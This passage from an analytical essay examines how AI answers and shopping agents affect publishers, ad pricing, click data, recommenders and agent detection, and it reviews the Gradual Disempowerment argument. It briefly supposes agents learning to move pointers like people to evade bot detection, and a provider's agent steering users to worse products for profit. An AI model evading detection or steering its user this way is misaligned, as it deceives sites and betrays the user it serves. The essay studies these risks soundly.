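The strength of this loop will depend on the query. Losing 38% of clicks increases the margin of error in a comparison of two guides by about 27%, which hardly matters for a query with 10,000 clicks a month but could matter for one with 50. Ranking models that need less click data, such as Google's RankEmbed, would also weaken the loop. Still, the loop is one reason paying publishers may not be enough, and Chan argues that a lasting remedy must replace the lost measurement as well as the lost revenue.

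The programming site Stack Overflow might be an example of subcritical content. PPC Land reports that people asked 1,442 questions there in July, 99% fewer than at the peak in March 2014. A large source of human answers has nearly stopped growing. It is unclear how much AI contributed, because the peak came more than eight years before ChatGPT. It is also unclear how much useful knowledge the web has lost, because programmers who get good answers from AI have less need to ask new questions.

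### When publishers close their sites to AI

In *When Search Eats the Web*, Peyronnet (2026) also finds a threshold beyond which content dies out, but starts from different assumptions. In this model, an AI search engine keeps a fraction *e* of each page's value and returns the rest to the publisher as visits. At *e* = 0 it works like an ordinary search engine, and at *e* = 1 it sends the publisher no visitors.

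Each publisher has a quality *θ* between 0 and 1 and compares two incomes:

income if open to the engine = *r*(1 − *e*)*θ*

income if closed = *ωθ* − *κ*

Here *r* is what search visits earn per unit of quality, *ω* is what alternatives such as subscriptions earn, and *κ* is the fixed cost of closing. The best publishers leave first because they earn the most from alternatives but pay the same fixed cost.

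Publishers that stay open earn less and so produce less. Peyronnet also assumes that they switch to content that goes out of date sooner, such as live data. If *n* is the rate at which open publishers' income can renew content and *λ* is the rate at which content loses value, the amount of open content settles at:

content = maximum × (1 − *λ*/*n*)

Once *λ* reaches *n*, the open content gradually disappears.

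For example, suppose *r* is 1, *ω* is 0.7, *κ* is 0.2, and publishers are spread evenly across the quality scale. Suppose also that *n* equals open publishers' income, and that *λ* rises from 4% a year when *e* is 0 to 8% when *e* is 1. These values are illustrative, not estimates.

| Value the engine keeps (*e*) | Publishers still open | Their average quality | Open content, as a share of the maximum |
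|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 92% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.50 | 85% |
| 50% | 100% | 0.50 | 76% |
| 55% | 80% | 0.40 | 57% |
| 60% | 67% | 0.33 | 28% |
| 65% | 57% | 0.29 | 0% |

Little seems to go wrong until the engine keeps half the value. Then the best publishers start to leave, and open content falls from three-quarters of its maximum to nothing as the engine's share rises from 50% to 65%. So small early losses are weak evidence that larger ones would be safe.

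Publishers' ability to leave can protect the open web as well as shrink it. In this example, an engine optimized only for the quality of today's answers would stop at 50%, because losing the best publishers would immediately make its answers worse. If closing cost publishers 0.65 instead of 0.2, they would all stay until the engine kept 95%. But content would die out at about 85%, so the same engine would destroy its own supply.

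Competition between engines doesn't solve the problem. Peyronnet proves that, under a condition on how the value of open content changes with *e*, adding engines pushes *e* towards the threshold. The best rate for society is below the threshold, even if users strictly prefer direct answers.

The two models differ most in how they treat information about quality. Peyronnet assumes that everyone can observe quality, so a lost visit matters only because the publisher loses revenue. In Chan's model, visits also show which sources are good, and losing that evidence drives people towards AI. Peyronnet's threshold also applies only to content that crawlers can reach. A newspaper that moves behind a paywall leaves the open web, but its subscribers can still read it.

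Zhao and Berman's results fit some of Peyronnet's assumptions. Closing does appear to hurt publishers, and their pages gained 68% more interactive elements relative to retail sites. But Zhao and Berman found no early sign that publishers were producing less journalism, since editorial roles made up a growing share of their new job postings. The study's main analysis ends in May 2024, before most of the changes that worry publishers.

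### What readers gain

Fewer visits can be good for readers. Someone who wants to know whether a machine fits a 60 cm gap may have to scroll past six advertisements first. The visit earns the publisher money but shows little about what she values, and a direct answer saves her time. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan accept that the benefit of easier searching could outweigh the harm to publishers, at least in the short run.

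The browser-extension experiment gives this view only limited support. Removing AI Overviews for two weeks made no measurable difference to how easily people said they could find information. Agarwal and Sen also found that the remaining visits did not last longer on average when AI Overviews appeared, though they should have if the summaries had mainly replaced brief, worthless visits. But a survey could miss many small time savings, and people who choose to ask ChatGPT presumably think it helps them. Accuracy also matters, and Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in AI Overviews.

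AI can also make content cheaper to produce. *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online* (Krasowski, 2026) models creators who publish when their expected income covers their costs. If AI takes 20% of their readers and cuts their costs by 20%, the amount of content stays the same, and if it cuts costs by more, the amount grows. Even when the web shrinks, the quality of what people read can rise if the AI is good enough to combine the remaining sources into something better than any one of them, whereas a weak AI takes readers away without making up for the loss.

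This account is plausible for content that is mostly writing. It is less reassuring for washing machine tests. AI can make the guide cheaper to draft, but much of the cost is in buying and running the machines, which someone still has to do to measure their noise.

### Who sees what people ask

Assistants collect their own signals. Someone who reads an answer about quiet washing machines may then ask which ones she could repair herself. She can also rate the answer, correct it or give up.

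These signals are much better evidence about the answer than about its sources. *NExT-Search* (2025) notes that most AI search systems receive only likes and dislikes for the final answer. A dislike doesn't show whether the system searched for the wrong thing, retrieved a bad page or misread a good one. The paper proposes letting people correct each of these steps, and having a personal agent infer their preferences when they don't. The corrections would restore some of the lost detail, but the agent's guesses could repeat its mistakes about the user.

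Better signals would still go to the company that runs the assistant. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point out that when people read answers on a platform, the platform keeps more of the data about their behaviour. The court order against Google requires it to share some search data with qualified competitors, but not with publishers. Agarwal and Sen note that visits help publishers learn what their audience prefers, which a payment for each citation would not do.

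An assistant company could give publishers summaries of what people asked without revealing who asked. A reviewer might learn that 3,000 people asked about repairs last month and that her guide didn't answer their questions. Without that information, she may spend next year's budget on measuring noise again.

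## What happens when clicks from people and agents are mixed

A reviewer may get no visit when an assistant answers from their buying guide. If an agent opens the guide in a browser, the reviewer gets a visit, but it can look like a person's. The advertisements load, the page-view count goes up, and any software that learns from clicks also learns from the agent's.

### The attention lemons model

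Hasan models what this does to advertising prices. The name "attention lemons" comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") and so offer a price that reflects the average. In Hasan's model, advertisers value a view by a person at *v* and a view by an agent at zero. They know the share of views that come from agents, *a*, but not which views those are. If advertisers compete with each other, the price of every view settles at the average value:

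price = *v*(1 − *a*) + 0 × *a* = *v*(1 − *a*)

Suppose *v* is 1p and agents make 20% of the views, so the price is 0.8p. An advertiser gains 0.2p on each view by a person and loses 0.8p on each view by an agent. People make four views for every one made by agents, so the gains and losses cancel. Publishers bear the whole cost, because their income from 1,000 views falls from £10 to £8.

The comparison with used cars fails in one respect, which is that advertising prices in Hasan's model don't spiral downward. When used-car prices fall, owners of good cars keep them, which lowers the average quality and then the price again. Hasan's readers decide whether to delegate without regard to the price of advertising, so the price falls in step with *a*. Publishers with mostly human readers could set off a spiral by switching from advertising to subscriptions, but the model doesn't include that choice.

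Hasan also argues that people delegate too much. A user delegates a visit when the benefit to her is greater than her own cost, such as the effort of checking the agent's work. She has no reason to consider the publisher's loss of *v*, or the profit *m* that the agent's provider makes. For everyone together, delegating is worthwhile only if:

her benefit − her cost + *m* > *v*

Users therefore delegate too much whenever *v* is greater than *m*. For example, suppose delegating a visit is worth 3p to every user, and users' costs are spread evenly from 0 to 5p. The 60% of users with costs below 3p will delegate. If *v* is 2p and *m* is 0.5p, the best share is 30%, because users with costs above 1.5p gain less from delegating than everyone else loses. At 60%, the total benefit is no higher than if nobody delegated.

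This result counts everything advertisers would have paid as a loss to society. If an advertisement would only have moved a sale from one washing machine maker to another, society loses much less than *v* when nobody sees it, and more delegation is justified. On the other hand, the model leaves out what readers lose when a publisher closes, which is a reason for less delegation. Hasan would correct the excess with a fee on delegation, but the right fee depends on the size of both losses, which is unknown.

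Publishers close when they can't cover their fixed costs. The reviewer whose guide costs £10,000 a year and earns £12,000 would break even when *a* reached about 17%. A publisher with the same income but costs of £3,000 could last until *a* reached 75%. Hasan's tipping point is the share at which no publisher can cover its costs, even with any income from charging agents for access.

Hasan proves that this point exists by assuming that at least one publisher makes a profit with no agents and that none does with only agents. The last publisher has to fail somewhere in between, but the proof doesn't show whether that happens at 20% agents or 95%. The model also fixes each publisher's share of traffic. In practice, a closed site's readers would probably go to its rivals, which would keep some of those sites open longer.

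### Agents that add visits

Hasan sets total traffic at 1, so every agent visit replaces a human one. But agents also make visits that no person would have made. A researcher at DoubleVerify, a company that checks whether advertisements reach real people, asked the AI browser Comet to find and buy body lotion, and Comet reported dozens of clicks and searches.

Hasan's price rule can be applied to this case too, although the paper doesn't do so. With *H* views by people and *A* views by agents, people make *H*/(*H* + *A*) of the views, so:

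total advertising income = (*H* + *A*) × *v* × *H*/(*H* + *A*) = *vH*

Income depends only on how many views people make. The table shows the difference when *v* is 1p.

| | Views by people | Views by agents | Agents' share | Price per view | Total income |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No agents | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 1p | £10 |
| Agents replace 200 views | 800 | 200 | 20% | 0.8p | £8 |
| Agents add 250 views | 1,000 | 250 | 20% | 0.8p | £10 |

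The price falls by the same amount in the last two rows, but publishers lose money only when agents replace people, so a falling price is weak evidence that publishers are losing money.

Delegated shopping does both. In the earlier example, five of 100 washing machine buyers use agents, which make 31% of the page requests. But views by people fall from 700 to 665, so total advertising income falls by just 5%.

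### Income that goes to the wrong sites

Mixing can move income from one site to another even if the total stays the same. Suppose site A has 900 views by people and 100 by agents, while site B has the reverse. Half of all views come from people, so the price is *v*/2. This is again a calculation from Hasan's price rule, not a measurement.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Views by people | 900 | 100 |
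| Views by agents | 100 | 900 |
| What advertisers would pay if they could tell them apart | 900*v* | 100*v* |
| What each site earns at the shared price | 500*v* | 500*v* |
| What each earns if B attracts 1,000 more agent views | 333*v* | 667*v* |

The two sites earn the same, although people read A nine times as much. Advertising income no longer shows what people read, and it now gives sites a reason to please agents. B could get the extra agent views by spreading one comparison table over several pages. Attracting people also pays less than it should. If A attracted 100 more views from people, advertisers would pay 100*v* more in total, but A would get only 76*v* and B would get the rest.

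The size of the error depends on the assumption that agents' views are worthless. Zagorski, an executive at DoubleVerify, argues that advertisers should distinguish fraudulent traffic from trusted agents that act for real people. The point is reasonable, since an agent shopping for a washing machine may well buy one, although DoubleVerify sells tools for making this distinction. Hasan also accepts that shopping agents would change the price. If an agent's view were worth half as much as a person's, A's audience would be worth 950*v* and B's 550*v*, but each site would earn 750*v*. A would lose 200*v* to B instead of 400*v*.

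Advertisers pay for some advertisement views by software. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* describes logs and invoices which suggest that advertising companies billed large brands for advertisements shown to bots. These bots identified themselves and ran in known data centres, so they should have been easy to filter out. AdExchanger reports that some buyers pay millions of dollars a year for filtering meant to prevent this.

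An agent in a shopper's browser is harder to classify. MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic* notes that an ad nobody saw may still count as a valid impression. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists "human-involved" exposure through agents among its grey areas. The council, which sets American standards for measuring audiences, expects to finish its new AI standards in early 2027.

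Hasan's advertisers pay less because they know the average share of agents, but real advertisers may not know it. Digiday's *When bots look like buyers* reports that some are nervous because they can't tell agents from people, and that a few have already withdrawn spending from publishers. If many withdrew spending, publishers' total income would fall even if people visited as often as before.

### Why an action can't show whose choice it was

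Even if a shop knows that an agent bought a quiet washing machine, it can't tell from the order whether the user asked for a quiet one or the agent's model selects quiet machines by default.

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, call this the agent attribution problem. They argue that for anything an agent does on its own, someone could have written a private instruction that would produce the same action. Outsiders who see only the action therefore can't tell whether someone instructed the agent, however good their software is. There are a few exceptions, such as when an agent reacts to news faster than a person could have typed an instruction. It then probably acted on its own, although a slow reaction doesn't show whether it did.

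Collecting more orders doesn't necessarily help a manufacturer learn what users want. Suppose 58 of 100 agents buy a quiet machine. This could happen if 40 users asked for one and the model chose one for 30% of the other 60, or if only 16 users asked and the model chose one for half of the other 84. Demand for quiet machines is two and a half times as high in the first case. To tell the cases apart, the manufacturer would need other information, such as what the users asked for or what the model buys without instructions.

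Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested how data from agents affects a click model, which predicts clicks while allowing for position bias. They used 370,737 posts from Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit whose users are all AI agents. The posts were written by 46,872 agents during the site's first 12 days, in January and February 2026. They scored agents on five signs of reliability, including a verified email address and a link to a known owner, and compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%.

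The model learned from the agents' upvotes. When lower-scoring agents supplied half of the training data, its AUC fell about 8.5%, from 0.640 to 0.586. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen item that got a positive response above one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, so the model lost nearly two-fifths of its advantage over guessing.

This result shows that replacing one group of agents with a less reliable one makes predictions worse. It doesn't measure the harm that agents do to human click data, because everyone on Moltbook is an agent. An agent with a low score may also have followed its owner's instructions perfectly. The data cover only 12 days on one unusual site, and they record upvotes rather than purchases. Still, the five signs separated groups of agents that behaved differently, so a site might be able to reduce the damage without knowing why any particular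 agent acted as it did.

### Predicting what agents will do next

Sites also use clicks to learn what each visitor likes. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (Li, Han and Zhang, 2026) tested whether this works for agents, using ten weeks of Moltbook data from January to March 2026. The data contained about 2.4 million posts and 992,000 comments by 175,000 agents. The researchers kept only the roughly 80,000 agents that had posted or commented at least five times.

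They trained nine methods on the first nine weeks. For each agent active in the tenth week, each method then listed ten forums that the agent had not yet used. The table shows what share of the new forums an agent went on to use were on the method's list, averaged across agents.

| What the method relies on | New forums found |
|---|---:|
| Forums that tend to share members with those the agent already uses | 2.4% |
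| The whole network of connections between agents and forums | 2.4% |
| The order in which the agent used its recent forums | 2.3% |
| Popularity, with the same ranking for every agent | 2.3% |
| A profile of each agent's tastes, learned from its activity | 1.5% |
| What similar agents use | 1.5% |
| A learned profile combined with the topics of the agent's posts | 1.3% |
| The topics of the agent's posts alone | 0.6% |
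| Random choice | 0.0% |

The differences among the top four methods are small enough to be due to chance. Three of them use the agent's own history, but they did no better than recommending the most popular forums to everyone. The methods that tried to learn an agent's tastes did worse.

Agents' descriptions of themselves didn't help either. An agent that called itself "crypto-native" didn't reliably go to the cryptocurrency forums. Predictions also didn't get worse when the researchers left a gap of several weeks between the training and test periods, whereas predictions about people usually do, because their tastes change.

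All the scores are low, partly because the average agent had used only about two forums. But lack of data can't be the whole explanation, because even among agents with at least 100 posts or comments, the learned profiles found only 0.24% of new forums, while the method based on shared members found 0.84%.

Li and colleagues suggest that many agents run on the same few models, remember little between sessions, and have owners who never gave them any tastes. They could not check this because they couldn't see which model an agent used or how its owner had set it up. The test also left out return visits, so it would not detect any strong preference that an agent shows by posting in the same forum every day. An agent browsing a discussion site may also behave quite differently from one that someone has asked to find a 60 cm washing machine.

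The result matters for people if sites train on clicks from both people and agents. Suppose 100 people look at a narrow washing machine, and 30 of them then look at another narrow one while 10 look at the bestselling full-size machine. If 50 agents also open the narrow machine's page and 30 of them then open the bestseller's, the bestseller leads by 40 clicks to 30, and the shop may start recommending it to people who have no room for it.

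Agents can also distort tests of recommendation software. Li and colleagues point out that unidentified agents in the test data would make personalised recommendations look less accurate than they are for people. Engineers might then drop a method that works well for their human customers.

### Recommender systems with two audiences

Some researchers think recommender systems, the software that picks products or content for each visitor, should treat agents as a separate audience. Sun (2026) argues in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* that an agent can state its goal directly, such as finding the laptop with the longest battery life under $1,000. The shop can then look for products that meet the user's conditions instead of guessing from clicks what she wants. The agent may also have records of her purchases from many shops, while each shop has only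 its own. But the agent's stated goal may leave out things she cares about, such as the laptop's weight.

*Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Spotify, proposes three tests of whether an agent should make a choice: how fully the user can describe what she wants, whether an agent can check the result, and how much harm a mistake would do. Reordering printer paper passes all three tests, and planning a honeymoon fails them all. For choices in between, an agent might draw up a shortlist and let the user decide.

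They recommend judging a system that serves agents by whether the product met the user's conditions and how often the user overruled the agent, instead of by clicks. The user's corrections would be useful evidence because they show where the user's choice differed from the agent's.

Sun expects people to keep consuming content themselves because the value of a song or video lies in experiencing it. This is plausible for entertainment, but Sun also includes gathering information, which people already delegate when they read an AI answer instead of a buying guide. Publishers of factual content will probably have mixed audiences of people and agents too. Neither paper tests its proposals on a working system.

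### Telling agents and people apart

These proposals work best if sites can recognise agents, and so far researchers have found this fairly easy under controlled conditions. In *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' moved continuously across the page. Some agents pasted their text, and others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys.

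A classifier that used only such behaviour achieved an F1 score above 0.999. A perfect score is 1, and F1 reflects both how often the classifier is right when it assigns a visitor to a group and what share of that group's members it finds. The score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a kind of task that wasn't in the training data. In some of those errors, the classifier may have mistaken one agent for another, which wouldn't matter much to an advertiser.

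Adding details of each visitor's browser and computer brought the score back to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the students used their own computers and the agents ran on the researchers' machines or in the cloud, so these details may have made the two groups easier to tell apart than they would be on a real site.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) identified visitors by combining their behaviour with details of how their software connects to a server. On their own test site, the method identified six agents, people and ordinary crawlers with 100% accuracy. But its F1 score was just over 0.6 after only three page requests, and many agents may need no more than that.

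Both studies tested their classifiers on agents that were in the training data, and none of the agents seemed to be trying to hide. Agents could learn to move a pointer like a person, and their developers will have a reason to teach them if sites block the ones they recognise. Tools already in use can also perform much worse than the classifiers in these experiments. Wang and colleagues found that Cloudflare's free bot controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. Other agents could identify themselves too, but doing so is voluntary.

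Advertisers don't need to identify every visitor to correct the payments to sites A and B. Suppose a tool catches 80% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of people. It would flag 12.5% of A's views and 72.5% of B's. An advertiser who knows the tool's error rates can then estimate each site's share of agents:

agents' share = (share flagged − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05)

This gives 10% for A and 90% for B, so the advertiser can offer A 0.9*v* per view and B 0.1*v*. Each site would then earn what its human audience is worth. Hasan rules this out by assuming that a site without agents still has to sell at the market's average price. But a site like A would have good reason to pay an auditor to show that its readers are people, and advertisers could notice that few of B's visitors buy anything. The correction depends on the error rates being similar on every site, and it would be unreliable for a page with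 only a few dozen visits.

If a site that learns from clicks deletes the ones it attributes to agents, it will learn only about people who still browse for themselves. Suppose 800 of a shop's 1,000 customers browse and 25% of them want a narrow washing machine, while the other 200 use agents and half of them want one. The shop would conclude that 25% of its customers want a narrow machine, when the true figure is 30%. Counting agents' clicks separately would keep the information about the people who use them. DoubleVerify has announced a product that counts agents separately for advertisers, including sessions in AI browsers such as Comet. But a separate count would still mix users' requests with the models' defaults.

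## The argument that societal systems serve people because they need them

Counting agents separately would show a shop more clearly what its human visitors do, but the shop also needs a reason to serve them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have always had a reason to serve people because they cannot run without them. AI could remove that reason by doing people's work and making their decisions. The argument has since reached general audiences, including in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), which opens with the new assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

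### Six steps from usefulness to powerlessness

The paper's argument has six steps:

1. Large societal systems, such as governments and economies, broadly produce outcomes that satisfy human preferences, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also stay in line implicitly, because they rely on human labour and thinking.
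3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other. A company can use economic power to change the law, for instance, and the new law can bring it more economic power.
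6. If several systems drift at once, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

None of this requires an AI system that seeks power. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper software is making a reasonable decision, and so is a minister who lets software draft a law because it works faster.

Kulveit and colleagues call the two kinds of influence explicit and implicit alignment. Implicit alignment is the degree to which a system serves people because it cannot run without their participation. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy and worry that they will refuse some orders. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

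A purchase doesn't fit neatly into either category. The paper lists consumer choice as explicit control, but it also holds that the implicit preferences revealed in consumer behaviour drive most of the economy. It uses "implicit" differently there, to mean that shoppers show what they want without stating it. A woman who buys a quiet washing machine chooses it deliberately, but she also gives the manufacturer £400 that it needs and, without meaning to, evidence of what she wants. An agent can make the choice for her, but she still has to provide the £400.

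The paper also distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs. In relative disempowerment, they may live better than they do now, but their share of influence shrinks. For example, people might spend £60 billion in a £100 billion economy. If the economy grows to £1,000 billion while their spending doubles to £120 billion, they can buy twice as much, but their share falls from 60% to 12%, and most producers would then serve other buyers.

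Something similar could happen to web pages. A buying guide might become more accurate because agents check its figures, while its readers gradually lose influence over which machines it covers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that creators may start catering to AI systems as consumers of culture. Sellers who test their product descriptions on AI models already do this in a small way. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a scenario set around 2049, describes another route, in which people keep making things but AI-run recommendation systems show their work to hardly anyone. This could happen even if every reader were human, so it is closer to the existing problem with engagement metrics.

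### The same argument for publishers and shops

For web markets, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. Web markets serve people tolerably well.
2. They do so because they need people's attention and money.
3. AI agents reduce that need.
4. Nothing else takes its place.

If all four are true, web markets will serve people less well as agents spread.

"Tolerably" is a low standard. The argument requires only that people do better than they would if producers could ignore them, and Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that today's systems are just or satisfy everyone. Online shops meet the standard fairly easily. Someone who needs a washing machine for a 60 cm gap, for example, can find one and send it back if it leaks.

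The argument is harder to make for social media, since engagement is a poor guide to wellbeing and many students would pay to be rid of TikTok altogether. If a site makes money by keeping people longer than they want to stay, those people might be better off if the site depended less on their attention. The argument is therefore strongest for content that people are glad to have found, such as a good buying guide.

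### Other reasons why web content is good

Producers have reasons to serve people besides attention and money. The law requires manufacturers to make washing machines electrically safe, whether or not customers ask. Many reviewers follow professional norms against recommending whichever machine earns them the highest commission. Volunteers write Wikipedia, donations fund it, and taxes fund official health advice. Axios noted that much of the web exists because people wanted to share what they knew.

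Someone who accepts the argument could reply that these also depend on people. Laws need voters, professional norms need the people who hold them to have jobs, and Wikipedia finds new editors and donors among its readers. Losing visits to AI summaries hasn't cost Wikipedia any advertising income, but it may make volunteers harder to recruit.

This reply works better for Wikipedia than for electrical safety. Safety law depends on people as voters and officials, and they can keep those roles even if agents read every product page. Attention explains which machines manufacturers make and which subjects reviewers cover better than it explains why the products meet minimum standards. If agents replaced all human visitors, people would be most likely to lose what they want beyond those standards.

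Being needed protects people mainly when they can withhold what others need from them. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin in an interview released in January 2026 that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." But plantation owners needed the people they enslaved and treated them appallingly. Conversely, many governments pay pensions to people whose work they no longer need, partly because pensioners vote and today's workers expect to grow old.

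Web users have been able to leave a site easily, because they only have to close the page. Leaving an agent could be harder if it holds five years of a user's preferences and she can't take them elsewhere. The agent's provider might then need her subscription as much as a website once needed her visits, but have less reason to fear losing it.

Oil states offer some evidence about what happens when an organisation stops needing people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by taxes from AI companies with one funded by oil, since neither relies on its citizens' work. It argues for taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to help citizens. But it describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Many Saudis and Omanis are comfortably off but have little say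 over their governments, which is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

Norway has a lot of oil too, but its government answers to voters, and it was a democracy before it found the oil. The comparison gives some support to the idea that outside income weakens accountability, but it also suggests that strong institutions can survive that income if they are built first.

### Losing attention and losing income

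AI agents clearly reduce the need for human attention, but they don't necessarily reduce the need for people's money, and the paper's economic case is mainly about money. If AI does most work more cheaply than people can, wages fall, people have less to spend, and producers earn less by making what people want. This could happen even if everyone still did their own shopping.

By contrast, an agent that buys a washing machine spends money that only its user can supply. Agents now place a tiny fraction of orders on the web, but even if they placed all of them, shops would still depend on the budgets of the agents' users.

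| | People choose for themselves | Agents choose for them |
|---|---|---|
| People keep their income | Roughly today's web shops | Producers need people's money but have to win the agents' approval |
| People lose most of their income | Producers can see what people want but earn less by supplying it | Producers need neither people's approval nor much of their money |

*Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly about the move from the top row to the bottom, whereas shopping agents move people from left to right. Evidence about wages is therefore of little use for judging whether agents choose well, and vice versa.

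When users give their agents a budget, they decide how much money an industry gets, but the agents have a large part in deciding which companies get it. Suppose 1,000 people each tell their agents to spend £400 on a washing machine. Manufacturers as a group need those people to have £400,000 between them, but each manufacturer needs only the agents to prefer its machine.

An agent's provider loses money when dissatisfied users leave, which gives it some added reason to serve them well. Suppose a provider could earn £20 by steering a user to a worse machine, and expects to make £120 from her in future if she stays. Steering is profitable unless more than one in six misled users notice and leave. Most would notice a leak, but far fewer would notice that a machine costs £15 a year more to run, so the threat of leaving protects users best against faults they can see.

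An advertising-funded publisher has even less protection, because readers' money reaches it only through advertisers, who pay for readers' attention. When an agent reads its buying guide for a user, the publisher earns nothing, even if the user has as much money as before.

### How people could lose their wages

The paper's only chart shows wages collapsing. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham traces the chart to a scenario by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which the tasks people can do have a maximum complexity, and AI can do all of them once it passes that maximum. In another of their scenarios there is no maximum, so some tasks always remain for people, and people keep their share of income at least at first. Societies might also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge.

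Nottingham would like to believe that tasks have no maximum complexity, but accepts the economist Phil Trammell's point that as long as people earn high wages, companies have a reason to automate whatever work people still do. Wages could therefore lose their share of income whether or not complexity has a maximum, though we can't infer when from either scenario.

If workers lose their wages, the owners of AI may spend some of what they save. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) calculates how much they would have to spend to make up for the lost demand in a market:

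share of the saving that owners must spend = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w* / (*w* − *c*)

Here *w* is the worker's wage for a task, *c* is the cost of having AI do it, *η* is the share of her lost wage that she recovers elsewhere, and *λ* is the share of her income that she spends in this market. Suppose the wage is £100, AI costs £40, she recovers 40% of the wage, and she spends half of her income in the market. Her income falls by £60, so she spends £30 less in the market. The owner saves £60 and would have to spend half of it there to replace her lost spending.

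Even if total spending held up, the money would be spent on different things. An owner who gains what 100 workers lost will not buy 100 washing machines. Producers would follow people's wishes as closely as ever, but those of fewer people. This is a more extreme form of the old objection that markets give more weight to people with more money.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a further stage, automation breakaway, which begins when capital and AI labour generate enough savings to maintain and expand the automated economy. Investors would no longer need wage earners' savings. But the capital would still have owners, and breakaway alone doesn't stop them from spending its income on things they want.

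People and AI may work together for a long time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, suggests that workers will compete against teams of people and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If these teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, the economy could drift away from those values even while people still take part in all of it.

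Shopping could change in the same way. Suppose an assistant recommends one washing machine, and the user opens the shop's page and buys it herself. The shop records a human visitor and a human purchase, even though the assistant did most of the choosing. From its records, the shop could therefore seem to need human attention as much as before, even though people's own preferences had less effect on what they bought.

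### People who push back

Other arrangements could replace the need for attention. An agent could pass on its user's requirements, which are often more informative than her clicks, or pay the reviewer for access to the guide. Supporters of the argument will find it hardest to defend the premise that no such arrangement will work, because nobody can prove that in advance.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* on similar grounds, arguing that its scenario contains only feedback that makes the problem worse and depicts a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In earlier technological changes, people organised, fought back and sometimes changed the technology's course.

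People and companies are already resisting changes to the web. Most top publishers have told AI companies not to crawl their sites, Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent, and a court has ordered Google to share search data with competitors. This supports Jedlička's point that the path is not smooth. But resistance does not necessarily restore people's influence. Amazon has advertising income to protect as well as customers, and large publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost visits. Jedlička also does not predict that conflict will lead to a good outcome. Fear of advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, the "social singularity" of the paper's title.

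### Tom Davidson's objections

The most detailed exchange about the argument began with *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power. Davidson agrees that people may lose their wages, but notes that some will still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they earn wages, governments can tax those wages. He therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people rather than lost by everyone.

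Kulveit replied that this puts more weight on the state, because property rights exist only where governments enforce them and taxes help people only if governments pass the money on. Davidson objected that wages depend on the state too. One of Kulveit's coauthors answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may not be able to. This is a good reason to think people without wages would be more vulnerable, but it doesn't show that governments would stop protecting them.

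They also disagreed about culture, a dispute closer to the one about web content. Davidson expects people with money to keep control of culture because they will decide what to consume, whoever makes it. Kulveit answered that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when they come largely from culture. He gave the example of Elon Musk, whose views he thinks are influenced by anonymous accounts on X run by people with almost no money.

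Galbraith and Hayek had much the same argument about advertising. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture and so would still control what shaped their preferences. A coauthor of Kulveit's replied that people already own the companies that produce clickbait. That reply seems right, if incomplete. Ownership determines who profits from content, and owners can profit from content that neither they nor its readers admire.

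### Could aligned agents give people more control?

Davidson's most important objection for the web is that handing decisions to AI could increase people's control. A competent agent that pursues its user's goals may achieve more of them than she could herself. She might lose nothing she cares about if she no longer compared washing machines herself. He thinks refusing to delegate to such AI could be a serious mistake.

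In reply, Kulveit asked whom the AI would be aligned with. He expects most institutions to use AI that serves the institution itself, not the people nominally in charge of it. For example, the British tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has little say over how the government spends it. Other readers thought this was a poor example of power slipping away quietly, because English kings lost much of their power through wars and revolutions.

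The distinction applies to shopping, whether or not it holds up as history. Walmart's assistant works for Walmart, while an independent agent is supposed to work for its user. Even if both did exactly what their developers intended, only the independent agent would be meant to find her the best machine from any seller.

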